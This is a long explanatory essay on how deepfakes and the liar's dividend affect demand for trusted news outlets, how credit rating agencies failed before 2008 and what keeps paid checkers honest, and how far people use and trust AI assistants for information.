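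The researchers tracked only the newspaper's own pages, so they could not see whether participants read less elsewhere. The model's main prediction, about the newspaper's position relative to its rivals, remains untested. A quiz is also much milder than years of exposure to fakes. One of the four researchers works for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

The same team has since run a larger trial at the newspaper. The registry entry for *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) describes about 150,000 subscribers split into three equal groups. One group got an article and quiz about spotting deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings of real people), another got an ordinary article, and the third got nothing. With groups that large, the team could measure retention about four times as precisely as before.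 The entry, last updated in October 2025, gives no results, and this trial also covers only people on the newspaper's mailing list.

### When readers suspect the outlet itself

Worry about fake content helps a news outlet only if readers think the fakes are published elsewhere. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a site where academics write for the public. The article carried either the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit, or a closely matched AI image, with or without a label identifying it as AI-generated. Participants could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter. The researchers waited until after this to ask them whether the picture was AI-generated.

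| Picture | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph with agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The type of picture made no clear difference to newsletter requests, but people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter. They also rated the site as less accurate and less trustworthy. Both patterns held even among people who had seen the real photograph.

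Almost half of those who saw the uncredited photograph thought it was AI-generated. Many were probably guessing, since the question allowed only yes or no. If that belief alone caused the 10-point gap, the site would be losing nearly five points of newsletter demand because people mistook a genuine photograph for AI.

Suspicion that the picture was fake may not have caused all of the drop in ratings and newsletter demand. The researchers did not assign beliefs at random, and someone who disliked the article might be readier to call its picture fake. Adena and colleagues therefore also looked at only the extra suspicion caused by the randomly assigned AI label. That suspicion clearly lowered people's ratings of the site. It seemed to lower newsletter demand too, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

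In the model's terms, the German quiz made people think Δ is large, which helps an outlet they already trust. A suspicious-looking photograph makes them think the outlet showing it has a high α. The quiz's participants rated their own newspaper 2.91 out of 3, so few would have suspected it, but most outlets do not have readers who trust them that much.

The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that only 37% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 48 countries and territories trusted the news, the lowest share since the series began in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48. This fall is consistent with the model of Campante and colleagues, in which trust falls everywhere. But the survey also found that social media and video networks had overtaken television and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way to get news, which the model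 would not predict. People are moving towards the places where fakes circulate most freely, presumably for convenience and entertainment, and any extra demand for trusted outlets has been too weak to reverse that. The survey report's lead author did note that people still largely trust the news providers they know best.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes also help liars dismiss true reports as fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend." The more fakes people think are in circulation, the more plausibly a politician caught on tape can call the recording a deepfake.

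Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, describe five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned from a video or a written account of a real scandal in which a politician had made offensive remarks. Some then read a statement, invented by the researchers, in which the politician called the story false and said that nobody could know what was true any more. In one experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read the false denial. The denial worked even on supporters of the other party, and it worked better than an apology.

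Denials mostly failed against video in experiments between 2020 and 2022. But fewer people had seen a convincing deepfake then, and there was some sign in the last experiment that denials were starting to work better.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a large effect for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the speaker was drunk. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the politicians' leadership ability averaged about 4.2 among participants who read that the video was a deepfake and about 3.0 among those who read an apology.

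This does not show that denial has become that much more powerful since 2022. Grohmann and colleagues compared a denial with an apology, and apologising for being drunk at work confirms the accusation. Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video evidence with silence, so the two results measure different things. Only about a sixth of the effect in the German study came from people becoming more likely to think the video was fake. The rest may come from the damage done by confessing. Most participants were also students, judging foreign politicians they had probably never heard of.

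A case from Sudan suggests that people with bad reputations gain less by calling real footage fake. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that embarrassing footage of him was AI-generated, but investigators later showed that it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that many people online did not believe him, and that some gave his record as their reason. His false denial seems to have misled relatively fewer people than actual deepfakes did.

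A denial can be useful even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses war crimes trials, where a commander who appears on video giving an unlawful order could say that someone cloned the voice. Judges may reject this, but the court first has to pay for experts and wait for their findings. A newspaper that publishes a leaked recording faces similar expense and delay when the person recorded calls it fake.

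The liar's dividend does not seem to reduce trust in the media as a whole, since neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found that a false denial had this effect. It harms a newspaper by making its true stories less damaging to the people they expose, so there is less to gain from a costly investigation. Schiff and colleagues also found some evidence that fact-checking can eliminate the dividend, which gives readers a reason to want someone who checks denials as well as stories.

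### Whether recordings ever stood on their own

Philosophers disagree about how much harm fake recordings could do. Regina Rini argued in 2020 that recordings act as a backstop for what people tell one another. A recording can show which of two witnesses is right, and people speak more carefully when they know that one may exist. If anyone can fake a recording, both benefits weaken, even for people who never see a fake.

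Don Fallis reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by asking how much information a video carries. To use invented numbers, suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe. If it happened, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will surface. If it did not, there is a 1% chance that a fake one will. On seeing such a video, the viewer should be about 85% sure that the minister is guilty. If fakes become easier to make and that 1% rises to 10%, the viewer should be only 36% sure. Even a genuine video is then weaker evidence than it used to be.

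Joshua Habgood-Coote replied in 2023 that recordings were never a backstop of this kind. People could learn from photographs and films because photographers, editors and archivists mostly followed rules about how to make and use them, and punished those who broke the rules. Fakes are as old as photography, and Soviet retouchers were removing disgraced officials from pictures before computers existed. On this view, deepfakes are a problem for the social rules around recordings, and people have repaired such rules before.

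Fallis's example can be applied to a newspaper that publishes every genuine video it gets but catches nine out of ten fakes. When fakes were rare, publication would have raised a viewer's confidence that a video was genuine from 85% to 98%. Once fakes are common, publication raises it from 36% to 85%. Trusted people can therefore restore much of the confidence that recordings have lost, as Habgood-Coote would expect, and their work matters more than before. But they can't restore all of it, and the effect depends on viewers knowing that the newspaper catches nine out of ten fakes.

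The two sides differ most over recordings by strangers. Millions of people would once accept a bystander's phone video of a police beating without knowing anything about the bystander, mainly because such a video was so hard to fake. Rini's account explains this better than Habgood-Coote's. The American experiments also support her account to some extent. Politicians' denials worked against a written account but mostly failed against video, so recordings carried an authority that a reporter's word lacked. But Habgood-Coote is probably right that when video passed through a newsroom or a court, much of its authority came from the people who handled it.

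### Signed recordings and labels

Technical standards could make it cheaper for an outlet to tell real recordings from fake ones, which would lower its α. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It attaches a signed history to a file:

1. The camera computes a short code from the image, which changes if anyone alters a single pixel.
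2. It signs that code, along with details such as the time and the device, using a secret key.
3. Editing software adds its own signed record of any changes.
4. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the code and check the signatures against a list of trusted issuers.

A valid signature shows where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the scene was real, because someone can point a signing camera at a screen. The signature is also lost when a person takes a screenshot or a website strips it from an uploaded file. Signing is voluntary. By 2025, some Leica, Sony and Nikon cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone could do it, but most phones in use could not. Some AI companies use the same standard to mark their output, and OpenAI committed to it for DALL-E 3 images.

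Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect, and requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. Publishers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Because of this exception, readers will not be able to tell from labels alone how much of a newspaper AI wrote.

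Labels that depend on readers noticing them may achieve little. In the study by Adena and colleagues, neither the AI label nor the agency credit changed many people's minds about the picture. An honest publisher that uses a label can also lose some of its reputation, and forgers will leave the label off. Marks that a newsroom's software checks automatically look more promising because they do not rely on the reader's attention.

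Who checks signatures also affects demand for trusted outlets. In the earlier example, with α at 0.25, the trusted newspaper had 73% of the reader's weight. If signatures help only its own newsroom and reduce α to 0.1, its share rises to 77%. If every outlet and platform checks signatures and the added error Δ falls by half, all the reader's sources become more accurate, but the newspaper's share falls to 71%. A good public system for identifying fakes would therefore leave readers better informed and slightly less dependent on trusted outlets.

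Signing recordings would also change how people treat unsigned ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability, from the public's point of view, that a genuine unsigned recording is fake. In an invented example, 90% of damaging recordings are genuine, and detection software catches half the fakes without ever flagging a genuine recording. If nobody signs recordings, one that passes the software has about a 5% chance of being fake. If 80% of genuine recordings carry a signature that forgers can't copy, nobody can plausibly deny those, but the chance that an unsigned recording that passes the software is fake rises to about 22%.

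Unsigned recordings will often come from people with older phones, or from witnesses who remove the signature because it could identify them. These people will need someone else to vouch for what they filmed. A newspaper can do this by interviewing the witness, matching the buildings in the footage to a map and finding other people who were there, and it can keep the witness's name confidential.

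## How credit rating agencies failed, and what makes paid checkers honest

A newspaper that vouches for a witness's footage checks it for readers, who pay for at least part of that work. Credit rating agencies check bonds for investors, but the sellers of the bonds pay the agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies with decades of good reputation gave their highest grade to tens of thousands of mortgage securities, and they later had to lower a large share of those grades.

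### What a rating is and who pays for it

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a bond's issuer is to make the promised payments. On the most common scale, grades from AAA, the highest, down to BBB are "investment grade", and lower grades are speculative. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most of the world's ratings. An investor can rarely tell whether a grade was right, because most BBB bonds pay on time for years, just as AAA bonds do. This makes ratings close to credence goods, which are goods whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them.

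Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors by subscription, but a subscriber could share a rating with any number of others for free, a problem newspapers also have. In the early 1970s the agencies adopted the issuer-pays model, charging the issuer (the company or bank selling the bond) and publishing the ratings for free.

Regulators then made ratings hard to avoid. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using grades from agencies it recognised to decide how much capital brokers had to hold, and other regulators followed. Under American bank rules from 2001, a bank needed $1.60 of its own capital for every $100 of AAA mortgage securities and $8 for every $100 of BBB ones. Even a bank that doubted an AAA grade could hold $6.40 less capital against each $100 of those securities than if they were rated BBB. Many pension funds could buy only highly rated bonds.

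A grade was therefore worth money to issuers and buyers whether or not it was accurate, and investors who lost faith in the agencies could not easily stop using them. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay.

### How risky mortgages became AAA bonds

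A bank would buy several thousand mortgages, put them in a pool and sell bonds that paid out of the homeowners' repayments. It divided the bonds into tranches, which are claims on the same pool paid in a fixed order. Losses hit the lowest tranche first and reach the top one only after wiping out everything beneath it. The design is sound in principle, since even a pool of risky loans will usually pay something.

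The BBB tranches were hard to sell, so banks bought them from many pools, combined them into a new pool and cut that into tranches, creating a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). Rating agencies graded about 80% of the CDO tranches AAA, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. The agencies justified those grades by diversification, because they thought that if one BBB bond failed, the others were unlikely to fail with it.

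An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB bonds, each with a 5% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The AAA tranche covers the top 80%, so it loses money only if more than 20 bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each bond has a 41% chance of defaulting in a slump and a 1% chance otherwise. Each bond's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the AAA tranche now has about a 10% chance of losing money. An analyst who studied the bonds one at a time would not have noticed the difference.

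The Commission used Moody's as its case study and found that the agency had very little evidence for its estimates of how likely each bond was to default or how correlated the defaults would be. Moody's based the default estimates almost entirely on the grades it had already given those bonds, without looking at the mortgages behind them, so any mistake in the first round of grades passed into the second. Former managing director Gary Witt told the Commission that Moody's had no good model for the correlations between defaults and so "made them up" by asking analysts how related they thought the securities were.

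In 2005 Moody's based a new model on data from the previous 20 years, when house prices had mostly risen and few borrowers had fallen behind. The model treated two mortgage securities as less closely linked than two securities made from car loans or credit card debt. Witt got approval to examine the bonds inside a few CDOs, but a contract dispute kept him from buying the software he needed.

Banks benefited from a lower assumed correlation because it let them sell more of a CDO as AAA and less as BBB.

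Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's gave AAA grades to 42,625 mortgage securities. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, a report on a 2010 hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, quotes that count from the Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides. Moody's gave 9,029 of those grades in 2006, more than 30 every working day, and later downgraded 83% of that year's AAA mortgage securities, which had been worth $869 billion. The share was even higher for CDOs. According to the Commission's report, the agencies downgraded 91% of US CDO securities in 2008. Late that year Moody's replaced its correlation assumption with one two to three times as high.

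Many of the AAA bonds made directly from mortgages eventually repaid most of what they owed, despite being downgraded. But investors had paid for near-certain repayment, and the downgrades alone forced some of them to sell or raise capital.

### Honest error or bent standards

Much of this could have been an honest mistake. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS built CDOs and kept many of the supposedly safest pieces themselves, which they would be unlikely to have done if they had known the ratings were wrong. Warren Buffett, whose company was Moody's largest shareholder, told the Commission that almost everyone in America had believed house prices could not fall far.

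At least one agency also departed from its own model, which a bad model cannot explain. The finance researchers Griffin and Tang compared the agency's CDO grades with its published limits on default risk. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the notes it graded AAA met only its AA standard. If the agency had followed its model and its standards, its AAA tranches would have been graded BBB on average and been worth 20.1% less. The agency adjusted grades by judgement, in the direction its clients wanted.

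Former staff described the pressure behind those judgements. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's unit that rated mortgage CDOs, testified that in 2000 he refused to rate a deal backed by telecom loans, and his managers praised him even though the company lost the fee. By 2007 managers had to explain every deal they missed. Mark Froeba, a former senior vice president, said that analysts had once feared getting a rating wrong more than anything else, but came to fear harming the company's market share most. Bankers could ask Moody's to keep a particular analyst off their deals, and Moody's sometimes agreed.

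Both men had left the company and had reason to blame its managers, but their account fits the staffing record. The value of the CDOs that Kolchinsky's group rated rose from $57 billion in 2001 to $320 billion in 2006, and he and Witt both said the group never had enough people.

### Ratings shopping

Ratings can also be too high when every agency is honest, because an issuer can ask several agencies for an opinion and publish only the most favourable. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Skreta and Veldkamp showed how this practice, known as ratings shopping, inflates published ratings even if each agency's own estimates are right on average.

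Suppose three agencies grade the same bond, and their errors are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the issuer publishes all three grades, investors can average them to get an unbiased estimate. If it publishes only the best, the grade investors see is too high by an average of 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of agencies, and for a simple bond on which agencies nearly agree.

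| Agencies the issuer asks | Average inflation, complex bond (error of 1) | Average inflation, simple bond (error of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.12 |

This explains why issuers could pay for ratings for three decades before the damage became obvious. With a simple bond, asking a third agency raises the best grade by about 0.03, which is probably not worth the fee. With a complex one, the gain is 0.28. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that securities became complex enough to make shopping for ratings profitable, without any agency having to become less honest. It also follows that adding another agency makes the problem worse, since it gives the issuer one more rating to choose from.

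Investors could correct for shopping if they knew how many agencies an issuer had approached. If it had approached three, for example, they would subtract 0.85 from the best grade. But an issuer does not have to reveal the grades it turned down, so a bond with one published grade may have been rated by one agency or by five.

Kolchinsky told the Commission that he managed to refuse only one particularly doubtful CDO while he ran the group, and that the banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA grades he wanted. Mortgage securities graded by only one agency were also more likely to be downgraded later, as we would expect if issuers shopped for ratings.

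Shopping of this kind can't have been the main cause, because most CDOs carried grades from at least two agencies. In the example, publishing the best two of three grades still inflates their average, but by 0.42 instead of 0.85. The threat of shopping may have mattered more than actual shopping. An agency that expects to lose a deal can raise its grade in advance, which leaves no rejected opinion to find.

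The same arithmetic applies to any client who commissions several expert reports and releases only one. A company could pay for five honest studies of its product and publish the most favorable, and a reader who checked that study would find nothing wrong with it.

### Why the agencies' reputations did not stop them

The agencies said in their defence that they would never risk their reputations for a fee. This is plausible if the reputation condition holds, meaning that the expected loss of future profit outweighs the gain from cheating. Two economic models describe circumstances in which the condition fails.

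*The Credit Ratings Game* (Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, 2009) divides investors into sophisticated ones, who know that an agency may inflate its clients' grades, and trusting ones, who take grades at face value. Trusting investors will pay more for a bond with an inflated grade, so the issuer can pay the agency more to provide one. Agencies therefore inflate grades more when more investors are trusting or when they expect to lose less from dishonesty. Both are likely in a boom, because few borrowers default and hardly anyone discovers which grades were too high.

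In their model, a market with two agencies is also less efficient than a market with one, because the issuer can buy both grades when both are good and show only the good one when they differ. They recommend that issuers pay the full fee before seeing the result, so that the agency gains nothing on that deal by inflating the grade. They also recommend that the law require every grade to be published. This would end selective publication, though a client could still take its next deal to a more lenient agency.

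Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) found in *Rating the raters* that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from something other than complex products. Suppose an agency earns a profit of 10 a year from ordinary bonds and could earn another 10 by giving every complex security an AAA grade. Only half of those securities deserve one, so an honest agency earns 15 a year. Each year, investors have a 5% chance of catching a lax agency, which then loses all its business. If next year's profit is worth 0.9 of this year's, an honest agency's future profits are worth 135.

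- One year of laxity brings in an extra 5 and has an expected cost of 6.75 (5% of 135), so the agency stays honest.
- If complex securities could bring in 20 instead of 10, laxity brings in an extra 10. The honest agency's future is now worth 180, so the expected cost is 9, and the agency cheats.

As business grows, a rating agency has more to lose, but the temptation to inflate ratings grows faster. Mathis and colleagues also found that once complex products dominate, an agency is certain to inflate ratings when its reputation is good enough, because investors then believe almost any rating it publishes. The agency builds a good reputation through honest work, uses it to pass off inflated ratings until it is caught, and then starts again.

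Moody's moved in the direction the model describes. Structured products, which include mortgage securities and CDOs, supplied about 33% of its revenue in 2000 and 44% in 2006. An ordinary company issues bonds occasionally and supplies a small part of an agency's income, but a handful of investment banks brought CDOs to Moody's month after month, so Moody's could lose dozens of deals by offending one of them.

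The way Moody's paid its managers encouraged them to think even more short term. Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000, and its senior managers began to receive stock options. The share price rose more than sixfold by its peak in 2007. A manager who sold at the peak kept the money even if the ratings later damaged the company's reputation. An organisation's decision-makers may therefore have little to lose personally even when its reputation is very valuable.

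### Whether more competition helped

For years before the crisis, legislators thought that reducing the dominance of Moody's and S&P would improve ratings. Fitch's growth into a serious third agency let economists test this. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries and years in which Fitch had more or less of the market. Where Fitch's share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, which matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less accurately. If the grades had been higher only because companies were safer, they should not have become worse at predicting defaults.

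But Fitch did not gain customers at random, and it may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for some other reason. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined corporate bonds, allowing for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Evidence on government bonds is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's grades were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller Canadian agency, did.

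It is unclear whether competition harmed the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, which did not collapse in 2008 as the mortgage ratings did. Companies publish accounts, agencies have a century of corporate defaults to learn from, and investors can form their own view. Froeba testified that Moody's ratings of some structured products stayed accurate because no other agency was competing for that business.

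Rating agencies also competed for business from the clients they graded, who could leave if they were dissatisfied with an accurate grade. In the laboratory markets of Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, by contrast, sellers competed for the buyers they served, and competition helped when those buyers could see what they had received and go elsewhere.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as an issuer chooses a rating agency. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement.

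The trial covered 473 factories in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them under the new rules at random and left the rest under the old ones. The evaluation organisation 3ie describes four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies back-checked a random selection of reports, which meant going back to a factory and measuring again.
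- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because the regulator could now see which ones were breaking the law.

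Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The problem in Gujarat was therefore not simply a shortage of honest or competent auditors. A firm's good record under one set of rules would have been little guide to its reports under the other, which is hard to reconcile with the view that honesty is a fixed trait customers can learn about from a firm's record.

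The experiment shows that the package of reforms worked, but not which parts were responsible. Random assignment, central payment and back-checks were introduced together, and no group of factories got only one of them. The fixed fee might have helped by ending price-cutting, since an auditor who charges too little to cover a proper visit has to make up the readings. The bonus started a year later, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, because auditors were also learning during that time that the back-checks were real.

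Pollution is also much easier to check than a bond. A second team can measure the same chimney within weeks, while back-checking a CDO grade might mean waiting years to see whether the mortgages default. A regulator could re-examine the method sooner, for example by giving a random sample of deals to analysts who have never met the client. That would catch favouritism and careless work, but not a mistaken belief about house prices that both sets of analysts held.

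According to 3ie, Gujarat's regulator set about changing its own rules in response to the results.

### What rating reform changed

Mathis and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme for ratings in 2009, which they called the platform-pays model. An issuer would pay a central platform, such as a stock exchange, which would choose and pay the agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to structured securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed after the crisis, instead required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 and did not set up the board.

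Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank had done little about the conflict of interest in letting issuers pay for their own ratings. The Senate investigators whose findings it covered wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their past ratings, which would have given investors the independent track record they lacked.

Other parts of the system did change. Dodd-Frank required regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, so American banks no longer get lower capital requirements just because a bond is AAA. A new SEC office inspects the agencies every year, and the SEC now requires them to keep sales staff out of rating decisions. Agencies that an issuer didn't hire can request the data it gave to the agency it did hire, and publish their own rating. In the European Union, a single regulator has supervised the agencies since 2011, and issuers of some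 repackaged securities must switch agencies every few years.

The agencies also faced some legal liability after the fact. They had long argued that a rating was an opinion, which American law protects as free speech. S&P nonetheless paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. By the time of these settlements, roughly a decade after the ratings, many of the managers responsible had left.

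Supervision seems to help somewhat. The study of government bond ratings found that agencies were less inclined to inflate grades for market share when regulatory pressure increased. But issuers still choose and pay their agencies, and the same three companies still dominate. No new class of complex securities has grown as quickly as CDOs did, so the agencies' quieter record since 2008 is weak evidence that the reforms would prevent inflated ratings if one did.

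### The conditions under which paid checkers fail

The mortgage ratings had several faults at once, so that case alone cannot show which ones caused the failure. Comparing it with corporate bond ratings and the two systems in Gujarat narrows down the possible causes.

| | Mortgage securities before 2008 | Ordinary corporate bonds | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
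| Who chooses and pays the checker | The issuer | The issuer | The factory | Random choice, central pool |
| How soon errors show | After years, and all at once | After years, but outsiders can check the accounts | Almost never | Within weeks, for reports picked for a back-check |
| Whether use is compulsory | Largely | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Whether checkers share a model | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
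| Result | Collapse | Mostly sound | Mostly false reports | Much more truthful reports |

Having the party being checked pay the checker is dangerous but does not always lead to failure, since corporate issuers also pay for their ratings. It did the most damage where the issuer could also choose the agency and nobody else could soon tell whether the ratings were good. That choice may well matter more than the payment. Ratings shopping would inflate grades even if a charity paid every agency the same fee, as long as the issuer decided which grades to publish.

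When errors take a long time to surface, checkers can more easily get away with bad work, and individual employees have less reason to be careful because they collect their bonuses first. Back-checks, in which a second checker reviews the work, address both problems because they can catch errors soon enough to matter to the first checker. They can be infrequent if the penalty is large enough. An auditor who would lose 20 times the gain from a false report if caught has a reason to be honest once the chance of a back-check exceeds 5%.

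Compulsory use did not prevent honest reporting in Gujarat, where the law required audits under both systems. Requiring a check does harm when the party being checked picks the checker, because the people relying on the result cannot choose a better checker or refuse to use the result.

Unlike the other three conditions, a shared model can make honest, well-supervised checkers fail together. In the example with three agencies, suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.75 because they use similar data and assumptions. Shopping for the best of the three grades then inflates it by only 0.42 instead of 0.85, but consulting all three also becomes less useful. A single grade has a typical error of 1. Averaging three independent grades reduces that to 0.58, while averaging these three reduces it only to 0.91. Investors who saw two or three agencies agree on a CDO in 2006 had learned little more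 than they would have from one.

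## How far people use and trust AI assistants for information

About half the adults in a six-country survey now use an AI assistant every week. This use is voluntary, whereas banks and pension funds used credit ratings partly because regulators gave them little choice. Most people who ask assistants factual questions trust the answers, though far fewer users say they chose AI because it is more reliable than other sources.

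*Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) describes a survey for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Between 14 August and 28 September 2026, the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each of nine countries (Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US). YouGov filled quotas for age, gender, region, education and political leaning instead of choosing people at random. The researchers disregard differences of two percentage points or less. Online surveys miss people who don't use the internet, so this one probably overstates AI use a little.

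The previous edition, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), covered only Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, as did the 2024 survey, so results can be compared over time only for those six countries.

### What people use assistants for

| Share of adults who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a standalone assistant every week | 18% | 34% | 51% | Six |
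| Use one every day | 7% | 16% | 28% | Six |
| Used AI to get information in the past week | 11% | 24% | 38% | Six, but probably nine in 2026 |
| Use AI to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% | Six |

A standalone assistant is one that people open on purpose. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) gives the 38% figure for "respondents across countries", and *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) attributes it to all nine countries. If it does cover all nine, the rise from 24% compares slightly different groups of countries, because the earlier figure covers only the original six. That can't explain much of the rise, since use in the three new countries would have to average 66% for use in the original six to have stayed at 24%.

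"Getting information" mostly means tasks people used to do with a search engine. In the six countries, 24% of adults used AI to research a topic, 20% to get advice and 18% to answer factual questions. People also see AI answers without opening an assistant. Across the countries surveyed, 57% had seen or used an AI answer in search results in the past week.

Few people use assistants for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its Digital News Report, found that 10% of people worldwide got news from chatbots each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It was also higher among people who already get plenty of news elsewhere, at 18% of the heaviest news readers compared with 7% of people who get news once a day.

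Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in the United States in August 2026. Fifteen percent of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, but 65% never did and only 1% preferred to get news that way (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). General use of AI is growing much faster. The share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*).

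### Trust among users and everyone else

In the nine-country survey, 75% of people who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers. The figure was 76% for advice and 72% for news. Few people said they distrusted the answers, and many had no strong view.

The Digital News Report asked the whole public about news from chatbots and found much lower trust. Only 20% trusted it, compared with 37% who trusted news in general. Trust was 44% among users and 17% among non-users. The gap between 44% and 72% may come from the questions, since people can trust the answers they received on subjects they chose and still hesitate to trust news from chatbots in general. The two surveys also covered different countries.

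The 44%, 17% and 20% fit together if "users" means the 10% or so of people who get news from chatbots every week. Out of 100 adults, the figures then work out roughly as follows:

| | Trust news from chatbots | Do not say they trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Get news from chatbots weekly | 4 | 6 |
| Do not | 15 | 75 |

People who use chatbots are much more likely to trust them than people who don't. But more than half of users don't say they trust them, and roughly three-quarters of the people who do trust them don't use them for news. A survey that measures only trust or only use is therefore a poor way to estimate the other.

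Only 12% of respondents to the nine-country survey were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 67% for news made by humans. Human oversight of the AI raised the 12% only to 19%. Most people apparently want a human to do the reporting, not just check the AI's work. They may find AI-written news hard to avoid, because newspapers rarely disclose when they have used AI to write an article.

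A person can consistently hold both attitudes. For example, someone who asks an assistant to explain a budget vote may trust the explanation because they assume a reporter was in the chamber. But the figures don't show how many people think this way, because the 72% is a share of people who already use AI for news, while the 12% is a share of everyone.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief about a source, and reliance is acting on what it provides. Surveys mostly measure use, which is easier to report. A student who asks an assistant for a date and then checks the date in an encyclopedia has used the assistant without relying on it.

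People often use sources they have doubts about. In the Pew survey, 57% of Americans who ever got news from chatbots said they came across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used AI every week despite widespread concerns about privacy and trust.

People say they use AI more for convenience than for accuracy. In the nine-country survey, where users could choose several reasons, 64% said they used it because it was faster or easier, 56% because they could interact with it, and 21% because it gave them more reliable information than other sources. People who get news from chatbots gave similar reasons in the Digital News Report, where 42% wanted more depth or explanation and 39% said AI was faster.

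Simon concludes that trust does not seem central to why people rely on AI, but the Digital News Report gives some reason to doubt this. Countries where more people trusted news from chatbots also had more people using them for news, and the relationship was considerably closer than for social media. The same was true of individuals. The Reuters Institute suggests that people usually have to choose to ask a chatbot about the news, while they often come across news on social media while there for something else.

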